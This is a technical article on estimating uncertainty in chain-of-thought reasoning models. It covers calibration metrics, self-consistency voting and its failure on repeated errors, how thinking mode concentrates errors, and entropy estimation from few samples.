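# Uncertainty estimation for chain-of-thought and reasoning models

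## What changes when an answer follows a long reasoning trace

Uncertainty estimation for language models means giving each answer a number that tracks how likely it is to be right. People use these numbers to decide which answers to accept, which to have a person check, and where to use more computing time. When a model answers immediately, the obvious number to use is the probability it assigns to the words of its answer. Since about 2024, the leading models have written a long text, called a trace or chain of thought, before answering. Traces often run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. They raise accuracy on mathematics, code and science questions, but they also change what the probability of the answer measures.

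### From question to trace to answer

A language model computes a probability for every token that could come next in a text. It generates by drawing one token from this distribution, appending it and repeating. A reasoning model works the same way, but its developers have trained it to produce long traces using reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. In the common variant, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer and rewards the trace if that answer is correct. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* that the reward depends only on the final answer, so a trace with an invalid step receives the full reward if its answer is correct.

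Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, write the process as two draws. Given a question $x$, the model first draws a trace $r$ with probability $p(r\mid x)$, ending with a marker that closes the thinking. It then draws an answer $a$ with probability $p(a\mid x,r)$, so that both the question and the trace bear on the answer. Many different traces can lead to the same answer. The probability that the model gives answer $a$ to question $x$ is therefore a sum over all of them:

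$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_r p(r\mid x)\,p(a\mid x,r).$$

$p(a\mid x)$ is how often the model would answer $a$ if asked the same question many times. Zhou and colleagues distinguish it from the probability of $a$ when the model answers without a trace, which involves no sum.

The sum can't be computed exactly because there are too many possible traces. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, note that the number grows exponentially with length; with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, a trace of 300 tokens has $10^{1200}$ possible forms. The standard approximation is to sample a few traces and average $p(a\mid x,r)$ over them. After a finished trace that probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so the average is close to the vote fraction, the share of sampled traces that end in $a$. Self-consistency, which takes the most common final answer,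 uses the same count.

Li, Qiang and colleagues try to avoid the sampling. Their method follows the model's attention weights (the numbers that set how much each earlier token influences the next one) from the answer back through the trace and keeps at most ten influential tokens. It then swaps one of these at a time for a plausible alternative and adds up the probabilities of the resulting variants, about seven on average. This takes little compute, but it covers only close neighbours of the one trace the model wrote, so the sum leaves out traces that set the problem up differently from the first line.

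### Confidence given one trace

Suppose a model reads an ambiguous word problem one way in 60% of its traces and concludes 12, and another way in the other 40% and concludes 15. Each trace closes with a sentence such as "so the total is 15", after which the model gives the matching answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. The formula puts $p(12\mid x)$ at 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 0.60. In a single run, the answer token has a probability of 0.99 whichever trace came up. That is the correct value of $p(a\mid x,r)$, but it is a poor measure of how settled the model is on the question.

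*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compares confidence signals with and without traces in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The paper scores each signal by how well it ranks right answers above wrong ones, from 0 for a random ranking to 1 for a perfect one. On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical problems with pictures, asking Qwen3-VL-8B to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 64% to 70% but lowered the score of its answer probability from 0.43 to 0.22. A version of the model that its developers had trained to reason reached 80% accuracy, but its answer probability ranked answers no better than chance (0.01). The score for agreement among ten sampled answers rose from 0.35 without traces to 0.68 with prompted traces and 0.77 in the trained version.

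Welch and colleagues attribute the loss in ranking quality to the trace committing to an answer. On a set of open-ended questions about pictures, they took the 3,900 cases in which the trace mentioned the model's final answer, blanked out every mention, and recomputed the probability of that same answer. Ranking quality rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 of the model without any trace. Blanking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is decent evidence for the mechanism, though it is less clear for mathematics, where random blanking did a lot of damage by itself. The loss also varies by dataset. On a set of expert-level exam questions, the ranking quality of the trained version's answer probability fell only from 0.45 to 0.36. All the models in the study process images, so the size of the effect may differ in text-only models.

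More sampling also cannot establish whether $a$ is correct, because even an exact value of $p(a\mid x)$ would measure only how often the model arrives at $a$. A model that has learned a wrong formula will give the same wrong answer nearly every time, so $p(a\mid x)$ will be close to 1 for that answer.

### Measuring whether a confidence score is any good

Calibration is the match between confidence and frequency. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, give the usual definition: a model is perfectly calibrated if, among the answers to which it attaches confidence $p$, exactly a share $p$ is correct. To measure the departure from this, one sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins of equal width by confidence and computes the expected calibration error (ECE),

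$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ their accuracy and $\mathrm{conf}$ their average confidence. Zero is best.

The Brier score is computed without bins, as the average of $(c_i-y_i)^2$, where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a constant confidence of 0.5 scores 0.25 on any set of questions.

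AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It depends only on the order of the scores. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones.

Take ten answers, six of them correct, and three ways of assigning confidence to them:

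| Confidence assigned | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to all ten | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 to all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.97 to the six right ones, 0.92 to the four wrong ones | 0.35 | 0.34 | 1.0 |

In the first row, all the answers fall in one bin with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is 0.3. Every pair of a right and a wrong answer ties, so the AUROC is 0.5. Lowering every score to 0.6 removes the calibration error, but the score still can't pick out the four wrong answers. The last row has the worst ECE and Brier score of the three, yet accepting only answers above 0.95 would let through only the six right ones. (Its ECE also depends on the binning. With twenty bins, the two scores fall into separate bins and the ECE becomes 0.39.) Anyone with some labelled answers can fix the last row by mapping 0.97 to 1 and 0.92 to 0, but no rescaling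 can separate right from wrong answers in the other two rows, where all ten scores are identical.

ECE can also mislead when one compares models or benchmarks. If a model reports about 90% confidence in every answer, its ECE falls when the questions get easier, even though it is no better at telling good answers from bad. Mei and colleagues tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 on five benchmarks and found that higher accuracy went with lower ECE, with correlations from −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Five benchmarks are too few to give the exact correlations much weight, but the arithmetic behind them is general, so a drop in ECE after a change to a model can simply reflect higher accuracy.

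### Before, during and after the trace

A reasoning trace takes time to generate, so confidence can be measured at several points, each of which informs a different decision. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three of these points.

Before the trace, confidence can be based only on the question, so it is an estimate of difficulty. It can be used to decide whether to send the question to a stronger model or how large a thinking budget (the limit on the tokens a model may spend on its trace) to allow. Li, Du and colleagues computed a score from the model's probabilities for the first token after the question and tested whether it predicted success, counting a question as solved if the majority answer over many samples was right. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the AUROC ranged from 0.26 to 0.73 across four versions of one 7-billion-parameter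 model that differed only in their training. In the version with the lowest AUROC, the score tended to be higher on the problems the model failed.

During the trace, the model has written a prefix $s$, the part of the trace up to that point, and the formula applies again with the prefix held fixed:

$$p(a\mid x,s)=\sum_{c}p(c\mid x,s)\,p(a\mid x,s,c),$$

where $c$ ranges over the ways in which the trace could continue. As the prefix grows, there is less left to sum over. Confidence at this stage can end a trace that is going badly, so that its remaining tokens go elsewhere. It can also trigger an early exit, in which the system ends a trace before the model would have and takes the answer it has by then.

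In a long reasoning trace, uncertainty about the next token can differ from uncertainty about the final answer. A model may split its probability between "so" and "hence" when the result is beyond doubt, or copy digits with near certainty through a calculation that began from the wrong equation. Grünefeld and colleagues measured both kinds of uncertainty at every token, in five models of up to 8 billion parameters, and trained classifiers on each kind to predict whether the trace would end correctly. Uncertainty about the answer was a slightly worse predictor than uncertainty about the next token.

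After the trace, confidence can help decide whether to accept the answer, reject it or hand it to a person. If there are several traces, it can also help choose among their answers, such as by letting only the most confident traces vote. With a single trace, the available quantity is $p(a\mid x,r)$, which has the same problems as the 0.99 above.

### What access each signal needs

Signals differ in what a user must be able to see, and that often settles the choice before accuracy comes into it.

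| Signal | What the user needs | Extra cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among sampled traces, answer entropy (the spread of the final answers) | Final answers | One full trace per sample |
| Stated confidence (the model's own reply when asked how sure it is) | Final text | A few tokens, or one short follow-up |
| Branching: several continuations from one prefix | The raw trace, and a way to make the model continue from it | Many continuations |
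| Token confidence | Next-token probabilities | Almost none |
| Step scores from a process reward model, a separate model that grades each step | The raw trace | One pass of the second model |
| Probe, a small classifier on the model's hidden states (its internal vectors) | The model's weights, and labelled answers for training | Almost none after training |
| Hedging words in the trace | The raw trace | Almost none |

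Everything in the table is possible with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, but most of it is not possible with closed models. Mei and colleagues observed in 2025 that the leading closed reasoning models generally give no access to token scores. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a user says that token probabilities have been unavailable for OpenAI's reasoning models since the first one, o1-preview. In another thread there, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another developer describes turning reasoning off to get them. These are users' reports, not OpenAI's documentation, but if they are right, the probabilities still available are for an answer produced without a trace, a quantity that Zhou and colleagues distinguish from $p(a\mid x)$.

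Raw traces are also scarce. Anthropic states in its developer documentation that the thinking text its interface returns is a summary and "never the raw chain of thought". Developers receive the full reasoning only as an encrypted copy, to pass back unchanged in later turns. According to Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking*, Claude Mythos Preview returns no thinking text by default and provides summaries on request. A step score or a count of hedging words taken from a summary measures only the summary, which may well leave out the hesitations.

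That leaves sampling and stated confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) tested both with three reasoning models on 17 tasks, and found that combining them over only two samples worked better than either one alone did with many more samples.

### Where long traces make estimation hard

Sampling is the most widely available method and the most expensive. Ten traces of 8,000 tokens each use 80,000 tokens for one question. Running them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the cost. Welch and colleagues note that sampling costs the most on models that reason at length, which is also where agreement between samples is most useful.

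Methods that score a trace step by step have to decide where each step begins and ends, because the steps are not marked. Short chains of thought often came as numbered lines, but a reasoning model's trace is running text with restarts, side calculations and line breaks that may not match the steps of the argument. Splitting the same trace at line breaks or at paragraphs can therefore produce different scores.

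A model may also correct its own errors within the trace. It might write that 17 × 24 is 398, check the product, and replace it with 408. A scorer can correctly mark 398 as an error, but it would be wrong to reject the whole trace because of it. Similarly, token confidence may drop at the error and recover after the check. The drop is a real signal about that step, but its relevance to the final answer depends on what the model writes next.

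The length of a reasoning trace distorts nearly every uncertainty score. If every token has probability 0.99, a text of 100 tokens has probability 0.37 and one of 1,000 tokens about 0.00004, even though the model is equally confident in each token. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens removes this effect, but wrong answers also tend to come with longer outputs, so a score can separate right from wrong answers simply by tracking length. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) emphasise this tendency in *U-Space* and also report their results with length controlled, to see how much of a score's predictive power is left.

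## Agreement among sampled reasoning traces

Because a model is usually almost certain of its answer after a single trace, a natural check is to sample several traces and see whether they agree. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, turned this into a voting rule. Given $K$ sampled traces with final answers $a_1,\dots,a_K$, the rule returns the most common answer,

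$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_i=a],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The models of 2022 had no reasoning training and wrote only a few sentences before answering. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Google's PaLM-540B solved 56.5% with a single trace and 74.4% by voting over 40.

The same count gives a confidence score. The vote fraction of an answer $a$ is

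$$\hat p(a)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}[a_i=a],$$

which estimates $p(a\mid x)$, the probability that the model reaches $a$ on a fresh attempt. If eight traces end in 12, 12, 12, 12, 12, 15, 15 and 9, the vote fraction of 12 is 5/8, or 0.625. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, separate two uses of this number. The fraction for the most common answer scores the result of the vote. If a user has already received an answer from one particular trace, the relevant number is the fraction for that answer, so a user who received 15 should attach 0.25 to it, not 0.625.

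Wang and colleagues found that the vote fraction rose with accuracy on GSM8K and proposed it as an estimate of uncertainty. Computing this fraction requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters.

### The assumption behind the vote

Voting relies on the hypothesis that correct traces reach the one right answer, even by different routes, while faulty traces scatter among the many wrong ones.

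Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its traces. If the other 70% spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each gets 7%, and a vote over enough traces will almost always pick the right answer. If 45% of the traces end in the same wrong answer, the vote will almost always pick that one, and more sampling only makes the mistake more certain. A single trace is right 30% of the time in both cases. The difference lies entirely in how the errors are distributed. (Once the model is right in more than half of its traces, the distribution of errors no longer affects the vote.)

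The top vote fraction sets an upper limit on a model's accuracy on a question, because the share of traces that are correct can't exceed the share that give the most common answer. If the top vote fraction is 0.4, a single trace is right at most 40% of the time, apart from sampling noise. The vote fraction sets no lower limit, so a model with a vote fraction of 1.0 could be always right on the question or always wrong.

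### Errors that every sample repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how often the second possibility occurs. For each short factual question, they generated one answer by always choosing the most probable token, then drew 15 more with some randomness. If all 16 had the same meaning and were wrong, they called the answer a self-consistent error. They counted these errors in nine models of 1 to 72 billion parameters on two sets of questions. As models grew, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly, so they made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

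They then tested error detectors on each kind of error separately. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy, which measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning, had an AUROC of 0.88 when the wrong answers varied and 0.46 when they were self-consistent. Much of this drop follows from the definition, because a score based on agreement is bound to miss errors selected for perfect agreement. But detectors that don't compare samples also did worse on self-consistent errors. The AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.63 for average token probability and from 0.92 to 0.79 for a probe on the model's hidden states.

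None of these models had reasoning training, and the questions mostly tested recall, where a false belief can produce the same answer every time. Multi-step problems give attempts more places to diverge, but the attempts can still agree on a wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, with 50 samples per question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each, and AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. The rank correlation (0 for no relation, 1 for the same order) between the share of samples that gave the majority answer and the correctness of that answer ranged across conditions from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME.

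GPT-4.1's samples agreed with each other more than GPT-4.1 mini's did, but its majority answers were no more accurate. On GPQA Diamond, its average top vote fraction was 0.89, against 0.82 for mini, and its majority answer was right 48% of the time, against 52%. In 77% of the entries, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, but 48% of those majority answers were wrong. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, which makes the precise figures less reliable. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with one prompt and recorded versions. GPT-4.1's samples again agreed more than mini's at equal accuracy, but 48 questions were too few to confirm the differences in calibration.

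Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step made high agreement a more reliable sign that its answer was correct. On GPQA, among majority answers with a vote fraction of at least 0.8, 39% were wrong without the instruction and 28% were wrong with it. In both cases, 59% of questions reached that level of agreement. GPT-4.1 mini has no reasoning training, so this result may not hold for reasoning models.

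Comparing the answers of different models can catch some repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. But models with independent errors would share even fewer. In an exploratory check, Ding found that GPT models and two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong options more often than chance would predict, which suggests that their errors are not independent. Agreement from a second model is therefore useful, but it is weaker evidence than agreement from an independent model would be.

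### Voting on questions a model usually gets wrong

Voting should lower accuracy on questions where wrong answers cluster. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples for every GPQA Diamond question from two small models without reasoning training. Voting lowered expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Total accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama.

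Both results arise because a large vote pushes the probability of a right answer towards 0 or 1. If the right option comes up in 30% of traces and a wrong one in 50%, a single trace is right 30% of the time but a vote over 64 is almost never right, so voting loses about 30 points on that question. If the right option leads with 40%, voting gains nearly 60 points. A model that usually prefers a wrong option therefore loses modestly on many questions and gains a lot on a few. The largest loss that Bahuguna observed on one question was 47 points, and the largest gain was about 70. Voting still raised the total score slightly. The high rate of harm mainly reflects how often the model's most common answer is wrong.

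It would help to know which questions those are, and agreement did little to identify them:

| Share of samples giving the most common answer | Qwen2.5-7B: most common answer correct | Llama-3-8B: most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 to 0.50 | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 0.75 to 1.00 | 52.5% | 28.6% |

For Llama, unanimous agreement did not indicate that an answer was correct. Its single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so there was little knowledge for agreement to detect. Qwen's answers in the highest-agreement bin were more accurate than its others but still wrong almost half the time. Using agreement among the first eight samples to decide whether to sample further also left accuracy essentially unchanged. Bahuguna does not explain why agreement failed. An attempt to extend the study to three reasoning models could not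 be completed on hosted services within a small budget.

### Switching thinking on at fixed weights

Isolating the effect of reasoning requires two systems that differ in nothing else, but different models also differ in training data, size and training method. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) therefore uses Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models, in which the same weights can produce answers with or without a thinking trace. The study is a single-author preprint from September 2026, so its findings need independent replication.

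Althoubi ran the 8-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes on 1,171 problems, with eight samples per problem and up to 32,768 tokens per sample. The problems came from MATH-500, the AIME and AMC mathematics competitions, GPQA Diamond, and MMLU-Pro, a broad exam with ten options per question. Four other models, two with reasoning training and two without, brought the total to 74,944 samples.

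The central measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random from the samples for one problem are the same. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, it is

$$C=\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

Suppose five of eight samples are wrong, three with the answer 12 and two with the answer 15. There are 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs of wrong samples. Both answers are 12 in 3 × 2 = 6 of these pairs and 15 in 2 × 1 = 2, so the collision index is $C=8/20=0.4$. $C$ would be 0 if all five wrong answers differed and 1 if they were all the same. The calculation ignores correct samples, so $C$ doesn't rise merely because a model is right more often. Problems with fewer than two wrong samples have no collision index, so the average excludes them.

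The table gives the average collision index and, in the last two columns, the share of problems on which at most three of the eight samples were right.

| Benchmark | Model | Collision index, thinking on | Collision index, thinking off | Problems mostly wrong, thinking on | Problems mostly wrong, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.51 | 0.38 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
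| AIME | 8B | 0.26 | 0.14 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.19 | 0.10 | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.25 | 0.22 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
| AMC | 32B | 0.59 | 0.16 | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | 0.74 | 0.61 | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 15.0% | 21.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.77 | 0.59 | 11.4% | 18.6% |

Thinking raised the collision index in all ten comparisons, by between 0.035 and 0.431, with a median of 0.133. The comparisons are not independent, because they involve two related models answering the same questions. The result is therefore weaker evidence than ten independent coin flips all landing the same chosen way, which would happen about once in a thousand attempts. Althoubi prefers the more cautious reading that two models' errors each became more concentrated on five benchmarks.

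The choice of problems explains little of this pattern. With thinking on, a model gets fewer problems wrong, so the index averages over a smaller and harder set, which may have more tempting wrong answers. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong samples on 25 problems with thinking and on 117 without. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems on which both modes produced at least two errors. One of the ten comparisons had only seven such problems and was dropped. In the other nine, the index always rose with thinking, by a median of 0.124.

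The individual comparisons are imprecise. On the mathematics sets, only 12 to 28 problems qualify for the matched analysis, and the tabulated intervals show only three of the nine increases clearly above zero, although the caption counts four. The evidence comes mainly from the increases' consistent direction. A prediction that Althoubi recorded in advance also held. On MATH-500, all four models with reasoning enabled had an index above 0.45, and all four without it were below that. The gap between the groups was small, from 0.44 to 0.48.

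Althoubi also points to the number of distinct answers, which for the 8B model across MATH-500 was 339 with thinking and 522 without. This is weaker evidence than the collision index, because correct samples for a problem all give the same answer, so a more accurate model will produce fewer distinct answers even if its errors are as scattered as before.

### The position of the options

On multiple-choice questions, samples can also agree because of where an option appears. If every prompt lists the options in the same order and the model favors, say, the second one when unsure, most samples will choose it and the vote fraction will be high. Ding permuted the options on GPQA Diamond and concluded that position accounts for part of the agreement. According to Althoubi's summary of that test, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 0.50 to 0.29, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing.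 Some of the correct majorities therefore also depended on the original order.

When sampling answers to a multiple-choice question, one can shuffle the options for each sample and count votes by content instead of by letter. If the model chooses by position, its votes will then spread over the options, and the vote fraction will fall.

Althoubi argues that a bias towards certain option positions can't explain the higher collision index with thinking on, because the weights and the question are the same in both modes. This argument holds only if the bias is equally strong with and without a trace, and Althoubi did not shuffle the options to check. The increases on the three mathematics benchmarks can't come from this bias, since their questions have no options.

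### Fewer errors, but more alike

More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, and a simple comparison appears to confirm it. On MATH-500, going from one sample to a vote over eight raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points on average for the four models with reasoning enabled and by 3.5 points for the four without. Althoubi rejects this comparison because the reasoning models started between 94.8% and 96.4%, with little left to gain. The fairer quantity is the share of the remaining errors that voting removes,

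$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}_8-\mathrm{acc}_1}{1-\mathrm{acc}_1},$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_8$ are the accuracies with one sample and with eight. On MATH-500 it was 0.25 for both groups. Over the other four benchmarks it was 0.16 with reasoning and 0.09 without, so reasoning models benefited more from voting there.

The last two columns of the table show why the loss does not appear in the totals. Clustered errors can make voting fail only on problems that the model gets wrong in most of its traces. Thinking made the errors more alike, but it also cut the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. This share overstates how many problems voting could decide, because it includes problems with no correct sample, which no vote can solve.

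The balance depends on the benchmark. On AIME, the share of problems with mostly wrong answers fell by a factor of about five, and the remaining errors were still fairly scattered. On GPQA Diamond, it fell by a factor of only 1.4, and two wrong answers matched about three-quarters of the time. Agreement is therefore less reliable for vetting answers to hard science questions than the average suggests.

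On problems where one to three of eight samples were right, the vote picked the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others. The difference was in the expected direction for both Qwen3 models, but it rests on few problems, and Althoubi treats it as only suggestive. Weighting the votes by other confidence signals did not improve on the plain vote in any of 280 tests.

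Althoubi presents concentrated errors as the mechanism that Bahuguna could not find. This can be only part of the explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models had a thinking mode. Errors on GPQA Diamond were already concentrated with thinking off, when the Qwen3 models' errors coincided more than 60% of the time. Random guesses among the three wrong options would coincide a third of the time.

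### Reinforcement learning and the variety of traces

Training may be one cause of concentrated answers. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) examined whether RLVR narrows the range of arguments a model will pursue. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME problems from several leading models, split them into steps, and used a language model to merge steps with the same meaning. This produced a tree for each problem, which branches where solutions take different mathematical directions.

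At a branch, Saha and colleagues took two continuations and computed the average log-probability per token that the tested model gave to each. They turned the two averages into probabilities that sum to 1 and computed the entropy of the pair. Equal averages give the maximum entropy, 0.69. Averages of −0.2 and −1.2 give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 and an entropy of 0.58. In nearly all of about 10,000 cases, models trained with RLVR had lower entropy, meaning stronger preferences, than models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's traces. These stronger preferences extended to continuations that differed in mathematical substance as well as wording. When the models wrote their own continuations, the RLVR-trained ones also produced fewer distinct branches for the same number of samples.

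This does not directly explain the thinking-on result, because Saha and colleagues built their trees from correct solutions only and so did not measure whether wrong answers cluster. They also compared two ways of training a reasoning model, whereas Althoubi kept the weights fixed. Any effect of RLVR on Qwen3's weights was therefore present in both modes, although it may appear mainly when the model writes a trace.

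Researchers also disagree about whether RLVR must reduce variety. *BODHI* itself reports better recovery from distracting steps and more reliable backtracking in mazes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to repeated updates on problems that the model can already solve. It reports that giving those updates less weight improved the chance of finding a correct solution among many samples. Its experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters and one training set. If its explanation holds for larger models, developers could reduce the loss by changing how they distribute training effort.

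### How far to trust a vote fraction

Despite these failures, agreement remains one of the better signals for ranking answers. Althoubi found it stronger than any single signal from hidden states, token probabilities, trace length or hedging words. On MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.92 with thinking and 0.95 without for Qwen3-8B, and 0.94 and 0.96 for the 32B version. On the other four benchmarks pooled, thinking lowered it from 0.87 to 0.81 for the 8B model and from 0.89 to 0.83 for the 32B. Taken separately, however, only three of the five benchmarks showed agreement working better without thinking. In vision-language models, Welch and colleagues had found that agreement ranked answers better after reasoning training. The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that reasoning generally makes agreement a worse signal.

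Scores on multiple-choice questions need separate treatment because lucky guesses limit any signal. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction $k$ of questions and guesses evenly among the options on the rest, with chance $c$ of being right. Its accuracy is then $a=k+(1-k)c$, which gives $k=(a-c)/(1-c)$. No signal from the model can distinguish a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is

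$$\frac{k}{a}+\frac12\cdot\frac{(1-k)\,c}{a}.$$

Google's Gemma-3-12B had an accuracy of 0.386 on the GPQA Diamond responses from which an option could be read, so $k$ is 0.18 and the limit is about 0.73. Agreement had a measured AUROC of 0.61, which is poor, but less so against a limit of 0.73 than against 1.0. The formula assumes that guesses are spread evenly across the options, but the collision results show that errors are uneven. If a tempting wrong option makes the model's guesses worse than chance, the true limit is higher.

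With eight samples, the most common answer's vote fraction can take at most eight values, and Yu and colleagues note that all questions with unanimous answers tie for the highest. An error repeated in every sample therefore gets the same score as the model's most dependable answers, and raising the acceptance threshold cannot remove it.

The error rate among high-agreement answers depends on the model and the task. Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose results Bahuguna summarises, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions, measuring consistency over reworded versions of each question instead of repeated samples. The models answered about 90% of the questions correctly, but 60% of their errors had a consistency of at least 0.8. About 6% of all answers were therefore both wrong and highly consistent, so accepting only consistent answers would at best have cut the error rate from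 about 10% to just over 6%. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA Diamond, the same cut-off of 0.8 left an error rate of 48%. Interpreting an agreement threshold as a probability therefore requires labelled answers from the same model and kind of question.

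## Estimating answer entropy from a few traces

A vote fraction describes one answer and ignores how the remaining traces are spread. If five of eight traces end in 12, the vote fraction of 12 is 0.625 whether the other three all end in 15 or in three different numbers. Answer entropy takes in the whole spread. If a model gives answer $a$ to question $x$ with probability $p(a\mid x)$, its answer entropy on that question is

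$$H=-\sum_a p(a\mid x)\,\ln p(a\mid x).$$

The entropy is zero when every trace gives the same answer and reaches its maximum, $\ln M$, when $M$ answers are equally likely. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. For the eight traces above, the entropy is 0.66 nats if the other three agree with each other and 1.07 nats if they all differ.

Entropy does not depend on which answer leads. A model that answers 12 in 90% of its traces and 15 in the rest has the same entropy as one with the shares swapped. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) points out that entropy alone therefore can't reveal a switch in the leading answer as a single trace grows.

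Free-text answers must also be grouped by meaning before computing the entropy. "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" mean the same thing, and counting them separately would make a model that consistently gives one answer look unsure. Kuhn and colleagues introduced this approach, called semantic entropy, in 2023. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) sample several answers, put two in the same group if each implies the other, and treat each group as one answer. They use a small language model to judge whether one answer implies another. On questions that drew several distinct answers, its grouping matched a human annotator's on 85% of answer pairs. Mistakenly splitting equivalent answers raises the entropy.

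Most tests of reasoning models use questions whose answer is a number or an option letter, so comparing final answers is enough to tell whether two traces agree. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning under Limited Supervision* (2026) applies semantic entropy this way to decide which majority answers are reliable enough to train on. The score depends only on the final answers, so two traces that reach 12 by incompatible routes count as agreeing.

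### Why a small sample gives too low a value

The probabilities $p(a\mid x)$ are unknown, so the usual method puts observed frequencies in their place. If $n_a$ of $N$ traces end in $a$, the plug-in estimate is

$$\hat H=-\sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\ln\frac{n_a}{N}.$$

This estimate is too low on average. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the true entropy is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Two traces agree half the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and differ half the time, which gives 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.35. No sample can give more than 0.69 here, so no high estimates offset the low ones.

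Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, give a general proof that entropy computed from observed frequencies is, on average, lower than the true entropy. Each observed frequency equals the true probability on average, but entropy is a concave function (its curve bends downwards), so random variation in the frequencies lowers the average entropy.

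The size of the shortfall follows from how much the frequencies fluctuate. A frequency from $N$ traces has variance $p(1-p)/N$, and the curve $-p\ln p$ has second derivative $-1/p$. Half the product of the two is a loss of $(1-p)/(2N)$ for each answer. Adding this up over $M$ possible answers gives a total of $(M-1)/(2N)$, to first order in $1/N$. The Miller–Madow correction, named after two researchers who published on the problem in 1948 and 1955, adds that amount back:

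$$\hat H_{\mathrm{MM}}=\hat H+\frac{M-1}{2N}.$$

Suppose a model's traces end in five different answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The true entropy is 1.16 nats. With eight traces, the formula gives a bias of 4/16, or 0.25 nats. The exact shortfall, averaged over every possible sample of eight, is 0.27 nats, so the plug-in estimate averages 0.89.

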